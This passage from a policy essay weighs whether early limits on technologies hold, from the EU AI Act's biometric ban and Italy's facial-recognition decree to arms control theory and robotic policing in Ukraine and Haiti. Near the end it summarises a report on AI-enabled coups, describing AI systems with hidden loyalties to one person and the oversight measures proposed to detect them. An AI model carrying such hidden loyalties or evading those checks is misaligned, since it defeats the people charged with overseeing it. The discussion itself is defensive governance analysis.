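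The European Commission, the EU's executive, originally proposed a partial ban on live biometric surveillance. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) attributes the pressure for stronger protection of rights to official bodies, including the EU's data protection authorities, and to civil society groups, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a complete ban. That December, after three days of negotiations, it accepted exceptions for the police, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025.

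Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only systems that identify people from a distance without their active involvement, in real time, in places open to the public, and for law enforcement. The ban therefore does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face. It also does not cover a shop that scans customers on its own behalf to catch thieves, though other rules apply to the shop. Police cannot escape the ban by adding a short delay to a live system.

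Even when all four conditions hold, the Act allows three uses:

- Police may search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
- They may try to prevent "a specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack that is a genuine and foreseeable threat.
- They may find or identify a suspect in certain listed crimes, if the maximum sentence for the crime is at least four years.

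The police cannot use these exceptions until their own country passes a law allowing it. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in a real emergency, when the police have 24 hours to request approval. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The police may look only for a specific person, except when they are dealing with a terrorist threat.

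Italy tested the EU AI Act's limits in the summer of 2026 with a draft decree on police facial recognition. In late July, the European Commission warned that using AI to monitor citizens in public was against the Act (Magenta, *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The cabinet approved a revised version of the decree on 4 August. *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (Sky TG24, 2026) reported that the revision kept the basic scheme but added safeguards. Both a prosecutor and a judge would have to review requests, the police could not keep a permanent biometric archive, and the privacy regulator gained a stronger role. The police would also have to delete images after seven days (il Giornale, *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*, 2026).

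The Italian rules took effect on 30 September, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026). The next day, McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) reported that the EU's fundamental rights agency was monitoring such systems.

On paper, Italy is using exceptions that the Act allows, so this does not show disobedience. The ban was narrowed mainly in December 2023, before it became law. The Commission's warning seems to have improved the Italian decree, although parties in the governing coalition had also disagreed about it. A regulator in Rome that answered to the cabinet might have found it harder to object. The Italian rules are too new to show whether judges will refuse requests or simply approve them.

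Police can also identify people later from recordings, which the Act treats separately from live identification, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) points out. Later identification may be just as frightening to someone deciding whether to join a protest. Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The digital rights group epicenter.works filed a complaint, and the country's data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, according to the group's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. Domestic oversight worked in this case, but only after the investigation and because an outside group complained.

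### Does the technology return under another name?

Sceptics argue that domestic limits fail because agencies bring the same technology back under another name. The National Data Center is the best evidence for this. Its opponents defeated the proposal, but agencies went on connecting records through matching programmes and shared systems.

But changing the name did not always work. In 1974 the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and supplies, was planning FEDNET, a computer network for agencies to share. Members of Congress saw the same danger as before, Vice President Gerald Ford warned that the network could help officials probe into people's lives, and the plan failed. Kraus reports that agency officials claimed to be astonished by the objections, much as Dunn had eight years earlier.

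The claim fits San Francisco poorly. The board prohibited killing people with robots, and the police could not make that lawful by calling the machine something else. The limit's weakness was that the board could openly repeal it. Italy allowed live facial recognition under that name, after weeks of public argument and through exceptions written into the Act. Facial recognition on recordings is closer to what the sceptics describe, because police can sometimes learn much the same thing by waiting to search a recording, but the legislators had openly chosen to treat recordings differently.

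Agencies tend to use whatever a limit leaves out. This happened with the data centre because opponents concentrated on the building and the central file, while every agency that held records still had a use for connecting them. A rule about what officials may do with linked records, such as the Privacy Act, at least applies whatever they call the system, but it can still leave out a great deal, as the Act's exception for "routine use" did.

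Some limits fail because nobody enforces them. The AI Act bans certain databases of faces. More than a year after that ban took effect, Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, reported that PimEyes, a search engine that finds people by their faces, was still operating. The responsible German regulator would say little about PimEyes, and Köver accused the German government of trying to get around the ban.

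## General explanations of why some early limits hold

States have obeyed the ban on blinding lasers, let the ban on bombing from balloons lapse, and never adopted the Baruch Plan. Scholars variously explain such differences by whether rivals can safely check on each other, how useful the weapon is, how much it disgusts people, and when the chance to limit it comes. Nearly all of this work concerns limits between rival states, so it applies only in part to a city council restraining its own police.

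### Can rivals check on each other safely?

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why rivals do not agree to arm less, since both could save money and keep the same balance of power. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by admitting inspectors. They therefore asked why states so often refuse inspections.

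Their model has two states, a builder that might develop a new weapon and a watcher that wants to prevent this. In each round the watcher can attack the builder, impose sanctions, build up its own forces or offer to settle their dispute. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to spend money on the weapon. The weapon may take many rounds of spending to develop, so the watcher has some chance of noticing in time. Inspectors improve that chance, but they may also learn things that would help the watcher in a war.

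Without an agreement, the builder arms and keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman show that it keeps them out only because inspections would weaken it in a conflict. It has no need to hide its arming, because the watcher already expects it to arm.

An agreement can hold only if monitoring is good enough that the builder would rather comply than risk punishment, but doesn't reveal so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the minimum monitoring needed to deter the builder exceeds the maximum that keeps the watcher in the agreement, no level of monitoring will work.

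A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that, compared with conflict, an agreement is worth 20 points to the builder and 10 to the watcher. If the builder cheats, it gains a further 30 points if it succeeds and loses the 20 points if the watcher catches it. When the watcher catches cheating with probability p, the builder does better on average by cheating if 30(1 − p) is greater than 20p. The builder will therefore comply only if p is at least 30/50, or 60 per cent.

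Suppose that the watcher's spies alone would catch cheating 30 per cent of the time, and that each further ten percentage points requires inspections that reveal secrets worth 2 points to the watcher in a conflict. The watcher loses 10 points by breaking the agreement, so it will keep the agreement unless the secrets it has learned are worth more than 10. They are worth exactly 10 at 80 per cent, so any level of monitoring from 60 to 80 per cent will work. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

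| Situation | Minimum monitoring | Maximum monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 80% | Agreement with inspectors |
| Each ten points of inspection reveals secrets worth 5, not 2 | 60% | 50% | No agreement |
| The same, but satellites catch 60% of cheating without inspectors | 60% | 80% | Agreement without inspectors |
| As in the first row, but successful cheating gains 180, not 30 | 90% | 80% | No agreement |

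If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could agree to give up any weapon, even a decisive one, because enough inspection would deter cheating. In the full model, which runs over many rounds, the builder can expel the inspectors before it arms, but agreements still fail because inspections reveal more than cheating.

### Three arms races

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on the arms races involving Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

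Iraq had hidden much of its weapons work before and after the Gulf War, so American spying could not show whether the work had stopped. Only very thorough inspections could, and they would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The CIA was trying to have him overthrown and had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

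Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without this trade-off. That goes too far, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have continued even if it had been sure he had no weapons.

The interwar case is more convincing, because the same governments reached different results for different weapons. They limited large warships in the Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 without any inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Armies and air forces were harder to limit without inspectors, because a factory for civilian aircraft could soon make bombers and any man of military age could become a soldier. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany. But Britain did not want anyone to see what the First Lord of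 the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", because France relied on a promise of protection that Britain could hardly keep.

A 1951 CIA study described the trade-off in the Cold War. More thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union hide less, but would also make the United States reveal more. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, when the United States wanted inspectors and the Soviet Union refused them. The two countries agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count silos from space. In the 1980s they negotiated over medium-range missiles on trucks, which satellites could easily miss. The United States demanded inspections of any site at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty instead put a sensor at one Soviet factory to tell banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing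 the permitted missiles' design.

The Biological Weapons Convention fits the model less well. The Soviet Union was strongly tempted to cheat, as its secret programme showed, and Western spies could not reliably catch it. Inspections would have exposed defensive research on both sides. The model therefore predicts no agreement, yet states signed one. The model does help explain why they never added inspectors. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme which found that the United States passed up a chance to secure routine inspections in Russia in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own work on biodefence.

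### Why some weapons are easier to check

The model does not predict which weapons will be hard to inspect safely. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe tried to predict this from two features of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what each version looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert one version into the other. When the two versions are hard to tell apart, states need more monitoring.

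Integration is how closely a technology is tied to a state's other military and civilian systems. When integration is high, monitoring the technology reveals more about those other systems. Inspecting a drone factory for armed drones may reveal information about many other drones the country makes, while inspecting a nuclear reactor reveals little about the country's tanks.

Vaynman and Volpe then rated every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for weapons, in the modern era. They left out components such as microchips, and supporting technologies such as electricity and codes. To make sure that they had missed nothing, they read the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies. Some changed so much over time that they split them into periods, making 29 episodes in all. Counting the episodes that led to an agreement gives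 this result:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Wide use | 16 of 16, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries | 1 of 5 |

By this count, whether states agree at all depends much more on distinguishability than on integration. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the weapon was easy to distinguish, and in only 4 of the other 11. Integration seems to matter more for the kind of agreement they reach. When a weapon was widely used and easy to distinguish, states usually relied on their own intelligence gathering, or restricted where and when inspectors could go.

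The history of space weapons illustrates both features. In 1967 states could ban nuclear weapons from orbit without requiring inspections, because there were few satellites and American intelligence could tell what they were for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also destroy it, and both armies and businesses relied on satellites. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and at one point the Soviet Union wanted to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon.

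Vaynman and Volpe also give a different explanation for the 1972 missile agreement, which is that analysts had become able to tell military missiles from space rockets. American satellites had found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union then used the same rockets and pads for both. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger. Both explanations are probably right, since a clearer view of the launch sites would have helped little while the two kinds of rocket looked the same.

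However, these ratings cannot explain why the chemical weapons ban has inspectors and the biological one does not. Vaynman and Volpe rate modern chemical and biological technology identically. Both have narrow military uses and wide civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Yet they group biological technology with the widely used technologies, where they expect agreements to fail, and chemical technology with the narrowly used ones, where they expect intrusive inspections. This grouping matches what happened, but it does not follow from the ratings. The ratings also cannot explain why states rejected international control of atomic energy in 1946 but accepted inspections under the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, since nuclear technology has the same rating throughout. Vaynman and Volpe do say that politics matters too, and that they set out to measure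 only the separate effect of technology.

### How much states want the weapon

A simpler explanation is that states give up weapons they can do without. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed limits on weapons from ancient India to the present. They built on the work of Crootof and Watts and concluded that states must both want a limit and be able to make it work.

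Whether states want to limit a weapon depends on how they weigh its military value against how horrible it seems. A weapon may seem horrible because it wounds cruelly, kills civilians indiscriminately, makes war more likely or threatens the social order. Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but states have largely given up gas and kept nuclear weapons.

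A limit is workable only if the line between what is allowed and what is forbidden is clear, and armies can respect it in the middle of a war. States also need some way to tell whether others are complying, though not necessarily inspectors. It helps if only a few states have to agree. Complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on submarines and bombing. A treaty's legal force seems to matter little, because fear of retaliation does more to restrain armies.

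Scharre and Lamberth list 44 limits and rate only six as outright failures. They call the ban on blinding lasers successful, the biological weapons ban generally successful with some exceptions, and the balloon ban short-lived. They count a limit as successful if it restrained what states did. That test is generous to some limits, such as the ban on weapons on the moon, where no state has had much use for them.

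From 1607, Japan's rulers almost entirely prevented the production of firearms for about 250 years. They did this to keep political control, not because of rival states. A government could evidently give up a very effective weapon for a long time if it faced no armed rival, but this limit protected the rulers from their subjects.

### Revulsion and the fear of reply

Others give more weight to disgust. Bans on poison and burning arrows go back to ancient law, and Scharre and Lamberth think these made the modern bans on chemical, biological and incendiary weapons easier to agree on. *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a ban can strengthen such feelings even in countries that never join it. Of the more than 50 countries that once made land mines, 41 had stopped by the time of the article. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs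 announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had not joined the ban on them. The article concedes that it is hard to prove the bans caused these changes.

Disgust explains some limits that a weapon's usefulness does not. Most armies refuse to use gas even though it is still useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. But they may also fear that the enemy will use gas in return. Disgust seems to protect people only weakly when they cannot retaliate. In the Second World War, Germany gassed people who could not respond in kind but never used gas against powers that could, and Syria's government has used it on its own people.

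It is also inconsistent. Scharre and Lamberth point out that many armies have given up bullets that expand inside the body, but police forces regularly use them.

### When the chance to agree comes

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) looks at when rivals reach agreements, whereas the explanations so far mostly concern the weapon. Vaynman counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and argues that such agreements become more likely when political change in one country makes others less sure what it will do.

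This can happen in two ways. States that have trusted each other informally may start to worry, and put their understanding in writing with light monitoring. Or states that expected each other to cheat may begin to think cooperation is possible, and risk it with heavy monitoring. Suppose a government believes its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat, then lowers its estimate towards 50 per cent when a new leader takes over there. The government still has no reason to trust its rival, but a well-monitored agreement is now worth trying. Vaynman points to 1987, when American officials were unsure about the new Soviet leaders and Soviet advisers were studying President Reagan's political troubles.

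The collapse of the Soviet Union fits this pattern, since in 1992 Russia agreed to visits to its biological sites. Roosevelt's death in April 1945 does not fit it. Stalin then faced an unfamiliar American president, but the United States made no offer on atomic weapons until the following year. This exception does not refute Vaynman, who claims only that political change makes agreements more likely on average.

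Collingridge's dilemma is also about timing. People know too little about a technology early on, and find it too difficult to control later. The Hague conference of 1899 illustrates the early lack of knowledge. Delegates foresaw that bombing from the air, gas and expanding bullets would cause trouble, but according to Scharre and Lamberth, they did not foresee how hard it would be to defend against air attack.

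Ignorance can also make agreement harder. A government may refuse to give up a weapon because it does not know how valuable the weapon will become. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that early bans should cover what a weapon is meant to do, as the laser ban does, because the weapon's technical details will change.

The second half of the dilemma is less reliable. The United States had worked on biological weapons for 27 years and knew from its own trials what they could do, but giving them up was still easy because its forces did not depend on them. In 1946, everyone knew what an atomic bomb did, but this did not make it any easier to control. Dependence on a weapon makes it hard to control, and that dependence may develop long after people understand the weapon or almost as soon as they have it.

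### Four cases and ten factors

The table compares four attempts on the factors these explanations use. The ratings for distinguishability and integration come from Vaynman and Volpe, with their ratings for the airship used for the balloon. The other ratings are judgements based on the history of each case.

| Factor | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Balloon ban, 1899 | Blinding laser ban, 1995 |
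|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Low | Low | High | High |
| Integration: military, civilian | Low, low | Low, high | Low, high | High, high |
| Could rivals check without inspectors? | No | No | Yes, as it banned only use | Mostly, as it bans use and transfer |
| Danger from inspections | High | High | None needed | None needed |
| Military value to leading states | Very high | Low for nuclear powers | Low at first, then high | Moderate, with a substitute |
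| Revulsion | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Clear line | Fairly clear | Depends on purpose | Clear | Clear but narrow |
| States that had to agree | Two above all | Many | The great powers | Many |
| Knowledge of the weapon's effects | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Dependence | Growing in the United States | Little | None | None |
| **Outcome** | Never adopted | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it | Lapsed, and great powers stayed out of the renewal | No known breach as of 2015 |

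Military value fits these four cases best. The United States would not give up the atomic bomb on terms the Soviet Union could accept, but it gave up germ weapons when it had nuclear weapons to use instead, and blinding lasers when it had dazzlers. Military value also explains the timing of the balloon case, since the great powers lost interest in the ban as aircraft improved. However, the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still built an enormous biological arsenal, so states can evidently disagree about a weapon's military value even when they have the same substitute for it.

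The balloon ban is the hardest case to explain with the two theories about monitoring. People would have seen bombs falling from the sky, so violations would have been obvious without inspections, but France and Germany still declined to renew the ban. The atomic bomb is the hardest case to explain with the revulsion theory, since its owners kept it even though it horrified people more than any other weapon.

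Coe and Vaynman would object that a weapon's military value should not prevent an agreement to limit it. If both sides give up a useful weapon, neither falls behind, and both save the cost. If one side would lose more than the other, the other can compensate it. This is a good argument when rivals are roughly equal. But in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and it is hard to think of anything the Soviet Union could have offered that the Americans would have valued as much. The Baruch Plan's order of steps made this worse, because the Soviet Union would have had to provide any compensation before the Americans gave up their bombs.

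Military value therefore seems mostly to determine whether leading states want a limit. If they want one but expect to be tempted to cheat, the trade-off between transparency and security in monitoring seems to determine whether they can get it. The medium-range missile talks are the best evidence for this. The missiles were about as useful in 1987 as in 1983, but the negotiators had found a safer way to inspect them.

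### What a handful of cases can prove

Four cases are too few to show which of ten factors mattered. If each case were counted as a success or a failure, and a coin toss decided whether each factor was present in each case, there would be about a 48 per cent chance that at least one factor matched all four outcomes exactly. A good fit in the table is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence when officials gave the same reason in documents from the time, as in the American review of biological weapons in 1969 and the British papers on disarmament.

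Findings from the larger collections depend on how their compilers chose the cases. Scharre and Lamberth listed mostly limits that states adopted and omitted failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan, which makes success look more common than it is. Vaynman and Volpe avoided this problem by starting from weapons instead of agreements. They also left out supporting technologies that would have made their theory look better. But they both devised the theory and rated the cases, and they found strong support for it in 23 of the 29 episodes and evidence against it in none.

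The collections also define success differently. Vaynman and Volpe count efforts to limit anti-satellite weapons as a failure because the superpowers signed no agreement, while Scharre and Lamberth count the same weapons in the same decades as a success because the superpowers held back anyway. Such unspoken restraint is easy to miss, and so are weapons that governments quietly dropped before anyone proposed a ban.

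Hindsight affects the ratings too. People can easily call a weapon useless after states have given it up, so explaining a limit by the weapon's low military value is circular unless someone judged that value beforehand. Ratings also depend on when they are made. A reviewer in 1985 would have called the 1972 treaty on missile defences a lasting success, but it later collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth rated the land mine ban generally successful in 2022, before several European countries moved to leave it.

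Forecasts are a fairer test because they are made before the outcome is known. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth thought that states might limit some specific military uses of AI, but not all. A year later Vaynman and Volpe predicted that limits on military AI systems would fail, because such systems are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and likely to be used everywhere. They thought restricting what armies do with AI would work better than restricting which systems they may have. The review conference of November 2026 gave the expert group on autonomous weapons a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, and those talks will be an early test of both forecasts.

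## Which lessons carry over to robotic enforcement

The earlier cases suggest an argument for limiting robotic enforcement soon. It has four premises:

1. Informed people already foresee robotic enforcement.
2. A limit costs less before institutions depend on a technology than afterwards.
3. Some early limits held, under conditions that historians can identify.
4. Those conditions exist for robotic enforcement, or people can create them.

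If all four claims are true, governments have a good reason to act now. The claims about foresight and cost are fairly well supported. The historical evidence is weaker, because most of it concerns rival states, while governments would often use robotic enforcement against their own people. Robots also lack some of the features that made it possible to limit other weapons.

### What robots do in late 2026

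Governments and campaigners expect robots to do more police work. Singapore wants AI-driven humanoids to help with dangerous police tasks and prison work by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026). In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects police forces as well as armies to use autonomous weapons.

Forecasts like these have failed before, but when Arendt repeated one in 1969, no such machines existed, and today there are thousands.

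Most of them are in Ukraine. Bidochko (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that by 20 August 2026 the country's ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions that year. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported more than 25,000 in August alone in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Nearly all of these missions were to carry supplies and wounded soldiers. In one brigade, 2 per cent of missions were combat. If that share held across the army, armed robots would have fought about 500 times in August.

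Some of those fights needed no soldiers present. In July a sea drone landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on a Russian-held spit where Ukraine had sent commandos two years earlier. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) reports that one remote-controlled robot held a front-line position for 45 days. A larger attempt failed when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers and Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

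Russia has ground robots too. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 of them in 2026, though its General Staff's own count since 2022 was lower, at 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Both numbers come from Russia's enemy, but they suggest a fleet in the thousands.

The case closest to robotic enforcement is in Haiti. Since March 2025, a government task force has attacked criminal gangs with explosive drones, mostly in the capital. The task force includes nearly 200 foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a private military company, and some Haitian police. In its first eleven months, it killed at least 1,243 people in about 140 strikes, according to a Human Rights Watch report cited in Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). The dead included at least 17 children and 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members,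 according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians.

So a few hundred people, many of them foreigners, can use robots to kill on a scale that once required a much larger force. But a pilot still steers each drone into its target, and drones cannot occupy a neighbourhood. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic checkpoint. He also thought the soldiers and police were too few to hold the districts they had recently taken.

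Police robots elsewhere do much less. The maker of Hangzhou's unarmed traffic robots says nearly 50 are working in about eight Chinese cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). NPR, however, described the "rise and fall" of American security robots.

| Use | Threshold reached | Who decides to use force |
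|---|---|---|
| Supplying and evacuating Ukrainian soldiers | Dependence, in some units | Nobody, as the robots use none |
| Armed ground robots in Ukraine | Between first possession and routine deployment | Usually a remote operator |
| Explosive drones against Haitian gangs | Routine deployment | A pilot |
| Traffic and patrol robots in China | Small-scale service | Nobody, as the robots use none |
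| Policing a population with few or no people | Credible idea | Not settled |

### What a limit would cost now

Ukraine shows how quickly limiting a technology can become harmful. In one Ukrainian regiment, robots make up to 90 per cent of deliveries, and one brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Bidochko describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back. Taking these machines away would kill people. The army also could not easily return to its old methods because it is short of infantry, as the title of Livingstone (2026), *‘We don’t have infantry’*, suggests.

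Police forces are in a different position. Hangzhou could put officers back at its junctions, and most of the world's police have no armed robots to give up.

A weapon can be hard to give up even when a government depends on it little, as with American atomic bombs in 1946. But governments can use police officers instead of police robots, much as armies could use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers. This is one of the best reasons to think an early limit could work.

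However, human officers are not always an available substitute. Haiti's government turned to contractors and drones because gangs controlled large areas that its police could not retake. And a ruler who fears that officers will refuse an order does not want more officers. The governments least likely to abuse the robots would therefore give up the least by accepting a limit.

Early limits also have drawbacks that are hard to foresee. A police force that gives up lethal robots may one day face a gunman whom only a robot could safely reach. This is a reason to keep limits narrow. A city can ban robots from killing and still send them to look for bombs.

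Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the research institute MIRI make a similar argument about timing in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. They expect monitoring to become harder as AI hardware spreads and more companies learn to make it. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, so governments may still fail to adopt a limit early, when it would be easier to enforce.

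### The debate over nuclear analogies

Much of the evidence that early limits can hold comes from nuclear history, and writers disagree about how far it applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics say the comparison fails because AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes mainly from private companies, and because experts disagree about its risks.

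Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, replies that an analogy can help even when the two things are not very alike. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, help people avoid plans that failed before, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. This defence is fair, but the review included only works that used a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations, so its sample leans towards people who had already found the comparison useful.

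Lessons from the early nuclear period also require caution because it happened only once. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a single large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise readers to study how the people involved formed beliefs and made decisions, and to put less weight on the Baruch Plan's failure.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* starts from the comparison with nuclear weapons, on the grounds that they threatened comparable harm and that hostile superpowers still managed to verify agreements about them. Those reasons suit a treaty between the United States and China better than a limit on police. The Atomic Energy Act is a closer nuclear precedent for robotic enforcement, because it divided control of a weapon among a government's own officials. It is also less encouraging, since civilians kept the factories but lost custody of most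 of the bombs.

### How robots differ from bombs and germs

Police and civilian robots can have the same bodies. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DEEP Robotics, a Hangzhou company, built one of the city's traffic robots on its existing DR02 humanoid. An inspector visiting the factory could not tell from the bodies alone which machines would go to the police. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, robots have low distinguishability and high integration, the combination that most often prevents agreement.

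Robots also need no scarce material like uranium, so the plan by Lilienthal's panel to have inspectors watch for unauthorised mines would not work for them. Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent, since few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip in 2025, to keep the chips in monitored facilities.

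Inspecting large concentrations of chips might detect a company training a powerful model to control robots, but not the robots themselves. The computer in Hangzhou's humanoid performs 275 trillion operations a second, a small fraction of what one H100 can do. A police force could run a large fleet without putting enough chips in one place to prompt an inspection.

Private companies now do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing AI whatever governments do. If one company refuses to sell armed robots, a competitor may sell them instead. In Haiti, a company also supplies many of the people who carry out the attacks, and a law that bound only police officers would not cover those people.

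No single event has shown everyone the danger of robotic enforcement, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz finds that several writers see the lack of a shared view of AI's risks as an obstacle to international institutions. Robotic enforcement is arriving in many small steps, and even the deaths in Haiti have not produced a comparable reaction. But the Baruch Plan failed despite Hiroshima, and states banned blinding lasers without a similar disaster. The danger of an armed robot is also easier to understand than most risks from AI, because anyone can see what a machine with a gun might do.

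A software update could change what a whole fleet of robots does overnight, much faster than a government could turn a nuclear power plant into a bomb factory. Adding guns would take longer, but a heavy robot can block a street or hold someone down without them. Relying on a software lock to keep such robots harmless would repeat the mistake Lilienthal's panel made in 1946, when it placed too much hope in denaturing uranium.

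Checking the software is hard too. Treaty inspectors could tell some Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no comparable test that experts on both sides would accept, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict a model's behaviour by examining it.

Finally, the government would be restraining itself. A rival state can offer to give up its own weapons in exchange, but citizens usually have no robots to bargain with. They can vote, sue or strike, though a strike matters less once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop giving a country an advantage over its rivals. There is probably such a point for robots used at home, because a government needs only enough of them to overpower its own people. That number may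 be small, so a limit on fleet size would have to be low to do much good.

### Five lessons and who proposes them

The proposal closest to the Atomic Energy Act comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a few people could use AI to seize power. It considers AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, including machines loyal to one person. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour each to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make enough of them.

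Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, or several senior officials would have to approve them, possibly with a judge able to veto. Armies would also buy AI from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the rest. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but hopes that removing them would be difficult enough to attract opposition, and that leaders who see no easy opportunity may never try. Separate control carries over partly, because it can slow a leader down but depends on people willing to refuse.

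Limits on a recognisable act carry over better. A robot's expected use may be hard to judge from its design, but witnesses can see and film a robot injuring someone. San Francisco's ban works this way, and it applies whether a person or a program chose the target, which a bystander usually cannot tell. Vaynman and Volpe favour rules on what armies do with AI for similar reasons. The UN human rights chief's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is also based on what the weapon does. A rule based on acts can still miss a good deal, including robots that only watch people or block their way.

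The biological weapons talks suggest that inspection should be built in from the start, because the parties have spent decades failing to add it later. Scher and colleagues do this in their draft treaty, which would give inspectors continuing access to the chips, have officials interview researchers, and let the United States and China each check compliance for themselves. They admit that this could leak sensitive information. A city inspecting its own police robots would have less to fear from leaks, so the lesson carries over well to domestic enforcement but poorly to agreements between rival countries.

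Forethought also suggests a simple check that a city could use. The city would record a digital fingerprint of each approved AI model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Inspectors could then compare it with the code from every robot in service. A match would show that nobody had changed the model, but not that the approved version was safe. To check its safety, Forethought recommends that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, but warns that these could be very difficult to find.

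Technical experts could become a political force again. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that about thirty scientists lobbied in Washington in late 1945 and gained influence far out of proportion to their numbers. But they were also easy to dismiss. The diplomat George Kennan said that in politics they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard over an open letter to Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise experts to learn politics and find allies, which may do more good than a little extra research.

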